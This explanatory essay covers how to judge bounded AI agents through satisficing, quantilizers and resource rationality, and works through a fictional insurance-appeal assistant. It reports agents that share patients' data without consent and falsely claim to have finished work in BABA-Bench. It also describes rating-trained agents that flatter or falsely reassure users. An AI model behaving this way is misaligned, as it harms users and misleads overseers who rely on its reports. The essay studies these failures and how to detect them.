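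The three procedures from the same paper show what the theorem requires. If each second of delay lowers a program's value by 0.05, the best program runs $r_3$ alone and is worth 0.7 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.35. Its answer has a quality of 0.7, so the right aspiration level is 0.7. The universal program runs $r_1$ twice and then $r_3$, which takes 11 seconds in total on the original machine and 2.75 seconds on one four times as fast.

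| Aspiration level | Value on the original machine | Value on a machine four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | never stops | never stops |

With the right level, the program goes from 0.15 on the original machine to 0.56 on the faster one, well above the 0.35 it has to match. With a level of 0.2, it stops after the first procedure and fails even on the faster machine. A satisficing program can therefore do about as well as the best one, but only if whoever sets the level knows how good the best program's answer is. Even then, users with the original machine would get less than half of the 0.35 they could have had.

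### A fixed level or the best the machine allows

Judges can use a threshold to assess an agent even if the agent doesn't use one to decide. For example, a judge might require each of four agents that fill in tax returns to get 90% of them correct, because volunteer advisers in the same town achieve that. This example assumes that the best possible score on each machine is known.

| Agent | Correct returns | Best possible on its machine | Reaches 90% | Bounded-optimal |
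|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | 82% | 82% | No | Yes |
| Desktop program | 93% | 97% | Yes | No |
| Online service | 97% | 97% | Yes | Yes |
| Older phone app | 75% | 82% | No | No |

The phone app is the best program its machine can run, but its users would do better with a volunteer. To help them, the provider needs a larger machine or has to pass difficult returns to a person. The desktop program is good enough by the judge's standard, but four in every hundred users get a wrong return that a better program on the same machine would have got right.

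A fixed level is practical because a judge can measure how far an agent falls below it without knowing anything about other programs. The phone app, for example, is 8 points short. Designers of learning agents also measure this kind of shortfall. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) distinguishes an agent's regret, which is its total loss compared with always taking the best action, from its "subjective regret", which is the total amount by which its rewards fall short of an aspiration level. The agent can observe its subjective regret as it runs, but not its ordinary regret, which depends on what the best action would have earned.

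A pass mark has the disadvantage of ignoring differences between programs that score above it. Suppose the tax agent's score is the average amount it saves each user, minus penalties for mistakes, and the pass mark is £40. One program saves every user £60. Another saves the same amount but makes mistakes that cost one user in a hundred a £1,800 penalty, so its average is £60 − £18 = £42. Both programs pass. If both can run on the same machine, the second fails under bounded optimality because the first scores higher.

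The judge could instead add a separate limit on the chance of a large penalty. Simon allowed for several thresholds at once, and regarded an outcome as satisfactory only if it reached all of them. He had three uses in mind:

- a group whose members each have their own minimum, like the minimum service for each group of users;
- a person with several aims that have no common measure, such as pay, climate and pleasant work in choosing a job;
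- an action with uncertain results, where each possible result has to be acceptable.

With separate thresholds for accuracy and privacy, the judge doesn't have to decide how much accuracy is worth a loss of privacy. But Simon's rule doesn't guarantee that any program can meet all the thresholds.

In that case, it matters whether the judge lowers the mark. Lowering aspirations makes sense for a house seller who would otherwise never move, but less sense for a minimum that users are owed, because a provider could bring the mark down just by failing often enough. Simon also described a more persistent chooser, who looks for new options before lowering their aspirations. A judge can ask the provider to try other programs, a larger budget or more staff before lowering the mark. The mark should also depend on something other than the agent's own results, such as how much harm a mistake would do.

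As with minimums for groups, a judge can first check that the agent meets the fixed level and then compare it with the best rival that also meets that level. The comparison gives providers a reason to keep improving agents that have already passed.

### Agents that use a level themselves

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies an agent that satisfices as it learns, choosing repeatedly between actions whose rewards are uncertain. The agent subtracts its aspiration level from each action's average reward, multiplies the result by that action's share of past trials, and picks the action with the highest product.

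Suppose an agent has correctly estimated the average rewards of two actions as 0.5 and 0.4. If the level is 0.45, the better action has a positive product and the worse one a negative product, so the agent settles on the better action. If the level is 0.6, both products are negative. Trying an action more often then multiplies its shortfall by a larger share, which pushes the agent towards the other action. The products balance when the agent takes the better action two-thirds of the time and the worse one a third of the time, for an average reward of 0.47, and the agent keeps switching forever. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* also finds this endless switching when the level is too high.

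A level that is too low can keep the agent on the worse action. At 0.35, both actions pass, and the agent compares them by multiplying each one's share of trials by its margin above the level. If the agent has taken the worse action in nine of its first ten trials, that action scores 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the better one scores 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, so the agent stays with the worse action. For users, the right level lies between what the two actions deliver, and the provider has to find it from experience. The same work examines agents that adjust the level as they observe rewards.

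Designers can also put a threshold in the wrong place, because it limits an agent only if reaching it ends the search. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) represents an aspiration level as a utility function that is 1 above the level and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises the average of this function still makes its chance of reaching the level as high as possible. Suppose a booking agent scores 1 if its user ends up with a table, and each reservation independently has a 95% chance of being honoured. One reservation gives an average score of 0.95, two give 0.9975, and a third raises it again, so the agent keeps reserving tables at the restaurants' expense. An agent that stops as soon as the chance reaches 95% makes only one reservation.

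Even then, an agent could reach its level by extreme means. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, notes that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to get a satisfactory result.

### Quantilizers

Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, is one of the designs that Cross and colleagues recommend against over-optimisation. It works as follows:

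1. Someone chooses a trusted distribution of actions, $\gamma$, such as how likely a human employee is to take each one.
2. The agent ranks the actions by their expected score on the stated objective.
3. It keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, measured by probability, and picks at random from what is left, in proportion to $\gamma$.

With $q$ = 0.1, the agent picks from the top tenth of what the trusted person might do. No action can become more than ten times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. If $p(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$, and $c(a) \geq 0$ is the harm the action does, then

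$$\sum_a p(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The agent's expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, even if nobody has told the agent what the harm is. MIRI reports that quantilizing gets the best results of any strategy with this kind of limit on harm.

For a worked case, imagine an advice service that ranks replies by expected user rating. Its human advisers send replies of four kinds:

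| Reply | How often advisers send it | Rating | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery that leads to a serious mistake | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |
| Excellent advice | 9.9% | 9 | 0 |
| Ordinary advice | 60% | 6 | 0 |
| Poor advice | 30% | 3 | 0 |

The top tenth contains all the flattery and all the excellent advice, so a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 flatters 1% of the time and gives excellent advice 99% of the time. If the value to users is the rating minus the harm, different choices of $q$ give these results:

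| Agent | Chance of flattery | Average rating | Expected harm | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the advisers ($q$ = 1) | 0.1% | 5.40 | 0.1 | 5.30 |
| $q$ = 0.5 | 0.2% | 6.60 | 0.2 | 6.40 |
| $q$ = 0.1 | 1% | 9.01 | 1 | 8.01 |
| $q$ = 0.01 | 10% | 9.10 | 10 | −0.90 |
| Maximises the rating | 100% | 10.00 | 100 | −90.00 |

Reducing $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.09 to the average rating but makes the harm ten times as large. The quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 is far from bounded-optimal for ratings, and users benefit from that. The best program for users always gives excellent advice and is worth 9, so the objective shortfall is 99 and the program shortfall is −98.01. If the provider could include the harm in the score, it would not need a quantilizer.

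The agent gives up some reliability and most of its originality. If the advisers send a particular outstanding reply once in 10,000 cases, the quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 sends it at most once in 1,000.

The guarantee also depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. If the advisers flattered 5% of the time, their own expected harm would be 5, and the limit for the quantilizer would be 50. *When to use quantilization*, a post by Ryan Carey, explains that the method assumes people may leave some failures out of the score, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. A common harm missing from the score, such as flattery that every adviser considers good manners, breaks that assumption.

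Repeated choices weaken the protection further. If a harmful plan takes five steps and the agent quantilizes each step separately with $q$ = 0.1, the plan can be up to $10^5$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle badly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks in which each action changes later situations, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the task.

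LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, but a rough version is easy to build from a language model. The provider draws ten replies from a trusted model and sends the one with the highest expected rating. Any reply is at most ten times as likely as it would be from the trusted model alone, so the same limit on harm applies. In the advice example, this agent flatters about 1% of the time, but in about a third of cases none of the ten replies is excellent or flattering, and its value to users is about 7.0 instead of 8.01. The trusted model must seldom do harm. A provider would have to test this, because a model trained on human text has also learned from manipulative writing.

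### Resource rationality and the charge that it excuses anything

Lieder and Tom Griffiths have turned resource rationality, the cognitive-science use of bounded optimality, into a formula. In simplified form, a person's best mental strategy is

$$h^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{h \in H_B} \left( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result of } h)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of running } h] \right),$$

where $H_B$ is the set of strategies that the brain $B$ can carry out. The cost is the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and capacity.

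The theory can explain apparent mistakes, such as people's tendency to overestimate how common terrible and wonderful events are. Lieder shows that someone who can imagine only a few possible outcomes should imagine each one with a frequency proportional to its probability times its distance from the average utility. If a disaster has a probability of 1% and a utility of −99, and the ordinary outcome has a utility of 1, the average is 0 and the two products are equal. The person should therefore imagine the disaster half the time, even though it happens only 1% of the time. They can correct for the extra weight this gives the disaster afterwards, but some bias remains when they imagine only a few outcomes.

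An explanation like this is easy to abuse, because a researcher who can choose the limits after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In the earlier example, a quick answer is worth 6 and takes 1 unit of computation, and a thorough one is worth 10 and takes 4. The quick answer is best if each unit subtracts more than 1.33 from an answer's value, and the thorough one is best if it subtracts less. A researcher who sees one person give quick answers can assume that each unit subtracts 2 and call that person rational, then assume that it subtracts only 1 for the next person, who gives thorough answers. Lieder's method allows this, because the last of its five steps, testing predictions, lets the researcher revise the assumed limits when the predictions fail.

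The reply is that researchers must establish the limits independently of the behaviour they want to explain. Lieder says that an analysis may stop with a substantial mismatch between prediction and behaviour if researchers have made reasonable attempts to base the limits on evidence. Researchers have some freedom in deciding what counts as reasonable, but they can't use the theory to excuse all behaviour, because an analysis can end in a mismatch. In the betting experiments, people's decisions were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

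Researchers can also predict what will happen when they change a limit. People estimating a quantity tend to stay too close to the number they started with. Lieder and his colleagues explain this bias as stopping early to save time. They predicted that it would grow when time was penalized more heavily and shrink when errors were, and two experiments confirmed this. A time penalty invented to fit one set of answers would give no reason to expect both changes.

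Limits are easier to measure for AI agents than for brains. A machine's memory, speed and token allowance are on record, so a judge can note them before seeing any scores. Suppose a provider says that its assistant forgets users' instructions because it can hold only 200,000 tokens. If the logs show that it forgets them after 20,000, something else is the cause. If full memory is the cause, a larger memory should help in long conversations and change little in short ones. The judge can record that prediction before the provider enlarges the memory.

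The cost of a user's time is harder to establish because no log contains it. A provider that assumes users lose £1 for every second they wait can justify almost any hasty answer. The judge should get the figure from users who know how much accuracy they give up for a faster answer, and keep to it even if the agent scores badly as a result.

A psychologist can take a measured limit of the human brain as given because nobody chose the brain's capacity. The provider chose the machine an AI agent runs on, so a judge cannot take its limits as given.

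## One agent judged from start to finish

A fictional assistant that helps people appeal refused insurance claims is simple enough to judge completely. The assistant's figures are invented, but the problem is common. Insurers offering plans under the US Affordable Care Act refused about 85 million claims for in-network care in 2024, or 19% of those they received, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*.

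The provider trains the assistant to get high ratings from users, who score it out of ten. Users give their rating when the appeal is sent, weeks before the insurer decides.

### The judge's choices

- Objective: the judge scores each case by what the user ends up with, after subtracting their time and trouble. A score of 0 means the user is as well off as if they had let the refusal stand. Scores can be negative, because a bad appeal may use up the chance of a good one.
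- People: every user counts equally. 90% of cases are routine, such as a missing form, and 10% are complex, such as a dispute over whether a treatment was necessary.
- Machine: every program gets the provider's present hardware and computing budget, and there are enough advisers to take the cases it refers.
- Measurement: the judge treats the programs in the table as all the machine can run, which no real judge could know.
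- Pass mark: the judge starts with the average and then adds a minimum for each group.

| Program | Value, routine | Value, complex | Average value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone to an adviser | 20 | 30 | 21.0 | none |
| Template letters | 50 | −40 | 41.0 | 8.0 |
| Sort cases and refer the complex ones | 44 | 30 | 42.6 | 7.0 |
| Reassure and file | 40 | −60 | 30.0 | 8.8 |
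| The actual agent | 42 | 10 | 38.8 | 7.6 |
| Ideal agent, for comparison | 60 | 55 | 59.5 | none |

The sorting program averages 0.9 × 44 + 0.1 × 30 = 42.6, the highest of any program on the machine, so it is bounded-optimal for users. It also has the lowest rating. The program that tells everyone their case is strong and files a quick appeal is bounded-optimal for ratings.

### The three shortfalls

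Subtracting neighbouring averages, from the ideal agent down to the actual one, gives the three shortfalls:

| Shortfall | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | 59.5 − 42.6 | 16.9 |
| Objective | 42.6 − 30.0 | 12.6 |
| Program | 30.0 − 38.8 | −8.8 |
| Total | 59.5 − 38.8 | 20.7 |

The negative program shortfall means users benefit from the provider's failure to maximise ratings. If further training produced the best program for ratings, the average user would lose 8.8 points. Routine users would lose 2 points each and complex users 70.

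The harm might not show at first, because training could turn the agent into the template program before the reassuring one. Ratings would then rise from 7.6 to 8.0 and average value from 38.8 to 41.0, so the provider would seem to be helping users, even though complex users would go from gaining 10 to losing 40.

Switching to the sorting program would instead raise the average by 3.8 points. Routine users would gain 2 points and complex users 20, so the switch would raise the average whatever the share of complex cases. A provider that accepts only updates with better ratings would reject it, because the rating would fall from 7.6 to 7.0.

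If the provider bought a larger machine but kept training the agent on ratings, the agent could use the extra capacity to produce more persuasive reassurance. The resource shortfall is therefore not necessarily the one to fix first, even though it is the largest of the three.

### When complex cases are rarer

Let $c$ be the share of complex cases. Template letters are worth $50 - 90c$ on average, and the sorting program is worth $44 - 14c$. The two are equal when $c = 6/76$, or about 7.9%. Below that share, template letters are the best program for users on average, although each user with a complex case still loses 40.

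| Share of complex cases | Template letters | Sorting | Reassuring | Actual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45.5 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.4 |
| 10% | 41.0 | 42.6 | 30.0 | 38.8 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 41.2 | 20.0 | 35.6 |

At 20%, the objective shortfall changes to 21.2 and the program shortfall to −15.6, so training for ratings would do even more harm.

The 10% share of complex cases is close to the break-even share of 7.9%, so the judge needs a precise estimate. If 20 of 200 randomly chosen cases are complex, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 14%, which includes 7.9%. The judge needs roughly 800 cases to tell the two shares apart. People should classify these cases, because the agent's own sorting may miss some of the complex ones.

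### Adding a minimum for each group

The judge also sets a minimum for each group. Suppose users could go to an adviser before the assistant existed. The minimum is then what an adviser would achieve, which is 20 for routine cases and 30 for complex ones.

The actual agent fails this test. It averages 17.8 points more than referring everyone would, but its complex users get 20 points less than they would from an adviser. Even the reassuring program beats referral on average, 30 to 21, while leaving complex users 90 points worse off.

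The choice of minimum for complex users matters most when few cases are complex:

| Minimum for complex users | Programs that pass | Best if 5% are complex | Best if 10% are complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All five | Template letters | Sorting |
| 0 | Referral, sorting, actual agent | Sorting | Sorting |
| 30 | Referral, sorting | Sorting | Sorting |
| 40 | None | None | None |

If 5% of cases are complex, choosing the sorting program over template letters gives each routine user 6 fewer points and each complex user 70 more. The average falls by 2.2. That seems a reasonable trade for not making some users' problems worse. With a minimum of 40, the provider would need a larger machine or more effective advisers.

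The sorting program only just reaches 30, and only if the advisers have time. If they could take only half the complex cases and the rest got template letters, complex users would lose 5 on average. The program would then miss the minimum, and its overall average would drop to 39.1, below that of template letters alone.

### Which figures a judge can get

A published evaluation of a working agent shows that evaluators can obtain the case mix, ratings and outcomes by type of case. In August 2024, Alibaba's shopping site Taobao tested a customer-service agent under human supervision. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 302 workers who supervised the agent with 345 who had no agent. Taobao classed only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats as suitable for the agent. The researchers recorded ratings on a five-point scale and whether customers came back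 about the same problem within seven days.

They also matched the agent's chats with similar ones that people handled alone:

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Difference in rating | Difference in repeat contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −0.86 | Not significant |
| Software called in a worker for a technical problem | 44.1% | Not significant | Not significant |
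| Software called in a worker because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | −0.93 | +6 percentage points |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | −0.52 | −3.2 points, weak evidence |

Ratings fell by nearly the same amount when the agent finished alone as when the customer became frustrated, but repeat contact rose only in the second case. Someone judging the agent by ratings alone would have missed this difference. Repeat contact is also an imperfect measure, because customers who give up don't come back.

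These categories are also weak because they depend on what happened during the chat, and a different program would have frustrated different customers. The insurance judge should therefore classify cases as routine or complex before any program handles them, so that every program is judged on the same groups.

Ratings can also improve without better outcomes. In an earlier Taobao experiment, Ni, Wang and colleagues (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026) studied software that drafted replies for human staff. Access to the software raised ratings by 0.042 points on average but did not change how often customers contacted staff again within three days. Among staff whose ratings had been highest before the experiment, ratings fell by 0.283 points and repeat contact rose by 0.9 percentage points.

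For insurance appeals, records of decisions measure benefit more directly. Independent reviewers in New York overturned 78.4% of 6,469 refusals of home healthcare, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. For genetic tests in cancer care, UCSF's *Insurance Appeals* reports an overturn rate of nearly a third across four states.

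A single success rate therefore means little unless the mix of cases is known. WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials* reports that Claimable, which sells AI-written appeal letters, puts its own success rate at 75%. That would be slightly below the New York rate if every case concerned home healthcare, and more than twice the four-state rate if every case concerned cancer tests. The comparison is rough because the public figures cover only appeals that reached independent review.

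Comparing people who used an assistant with people who didn't can also mislead, unless they were assigned at random. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) studied 1.13 million complaints to the US consumer finance regulator and estimated that using a language model raised the chance of a favourable result by 6.9 percentage points. But the people who used one would have been more likely to do badly without it, so a simple comparison of success rates would understate the benefit.

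The closest test to the invented example is *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), which has 47 simulated cases built from real ones in which advocates helped patients get care. All three researchers are affiliated with Baba, the company the test is named after. An agent passes a case only if it achieves every required outcome without breaking rules on permission, evidence and prohibited actions.

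Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 each passed 52.5% of their runs overall and 29.0% on hard cases. On light cases, Claude passed 74.1% and Grok 92.6%. With a mix of 90% light and 10% hard cases, Claude would average about 70% and Grok about 86%. The gap may be partly luck, because there were only nine light cases. A judge can recalculate an average this way only if the results are published by case type.

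Success alone did not show that an agent had behaved properly. Across 14 models, agents broke a rule in 28% of the runs where they achieved every required outcome, often by sharing a patient's information without consent. The share rose from 11% on light cases to 45% on hard ones. Agents' own reports were also unreliable, since 32% of their clear claims to have finished came from runs where they had not achieved every required outcome.

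The score also determines how much a smaller computing budget seems to matter. When Vasudevan and colleagues reduced Muse Spark 1.2's reasoning to the minimum, the share of runs that achieved every outcome fell by 8.5 percentage points, but the pass rate fell by 27 points, so a provider that counted only outcomes would have missed most of the decline.

The insurance example assumes a complete list of programs, which no study can supply. Without that list, the judge knows only that the agent falls between 3.8 and 20.7 points short of the best program for users. The lower figure comes from comparing the agent with the sorting program, and the upper figure comes from comparing it with the ideal agent, whose score would itself be an estimate.

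### The verdict in writing

A judge's finding on the insurance assistant could read as follows:

The assistant fails. It is worth 38.8 points to the average user, compared with 21 for an adviser, but users with complex cases get 10 from it and would get 30 from an adviser. This verdict assumes that one case in ten is complex, that all users count equally, and that each group should get at least what an adviser would achieve. It also assumes that the computing budget is fixed, that advisers can take every case a program refers, and that the machine can run no better program than those tested, though a better one may exist. We scored every program on both kinds of case, using insurers' decisions and users' reports of their time and costs. The sorting program serves both groups better than the present agent does, but users rate it lower. The resource shortfall of 16.9 is uncertain because we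 estimated the ideal agent's score. We also do not know what happened to users who stopped replying, or whether advisers could cope if complex cases became more common. We recommend first training the assistant on the results of appeals instead of ratings, scored separately for each group, and then installing the sorting program, which needs no new hardware. After that, we suggest considering a larger machine and testing whether it helps users enough to justify its cost.

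The provider could install the sorting program on the first day, but it should change the training objective before that, because another round of training on ratings would remove the program.

A different agent might need a different order. If the objective shortfall were close to zero and the program shortfall were large and positive, the provider should improve the program through better training or software. If both were close to zero, only a larger budget or more help from people would make much difference.

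### Errors and how to notice them

Most mistakes in a judgment like this leave some trace in the records:

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Treating ratings as benefit | Ratings rise, but insurers overturn no more refusals. |
| Taking a negative program shortfall as proof of a good agent | A program on the same machine serves every group better. |
| Using an outdated case mix | The average changes while each group's results stay the same. |
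| Letting the agent decide which cases are complex | The share of complex cases jumps after a software update. |
| Relying on the average alone | Complaints come mainly from one kind of case. |
| Counting the provider's software as part of the machine | A new prompt or memory setting improves results at no extra cost. |
| Leaving advisers out of the budget | Waiting times grow as the assistant refers more cases. |
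| Testing only against weak rivals | A simple program that someone built in a few days does better. |
| Trusting the agent's account of its work | The agent reports appeals that the insurer never received. |
| Ignoring people who drop out | Far more users open cases than ever receive a decision. |
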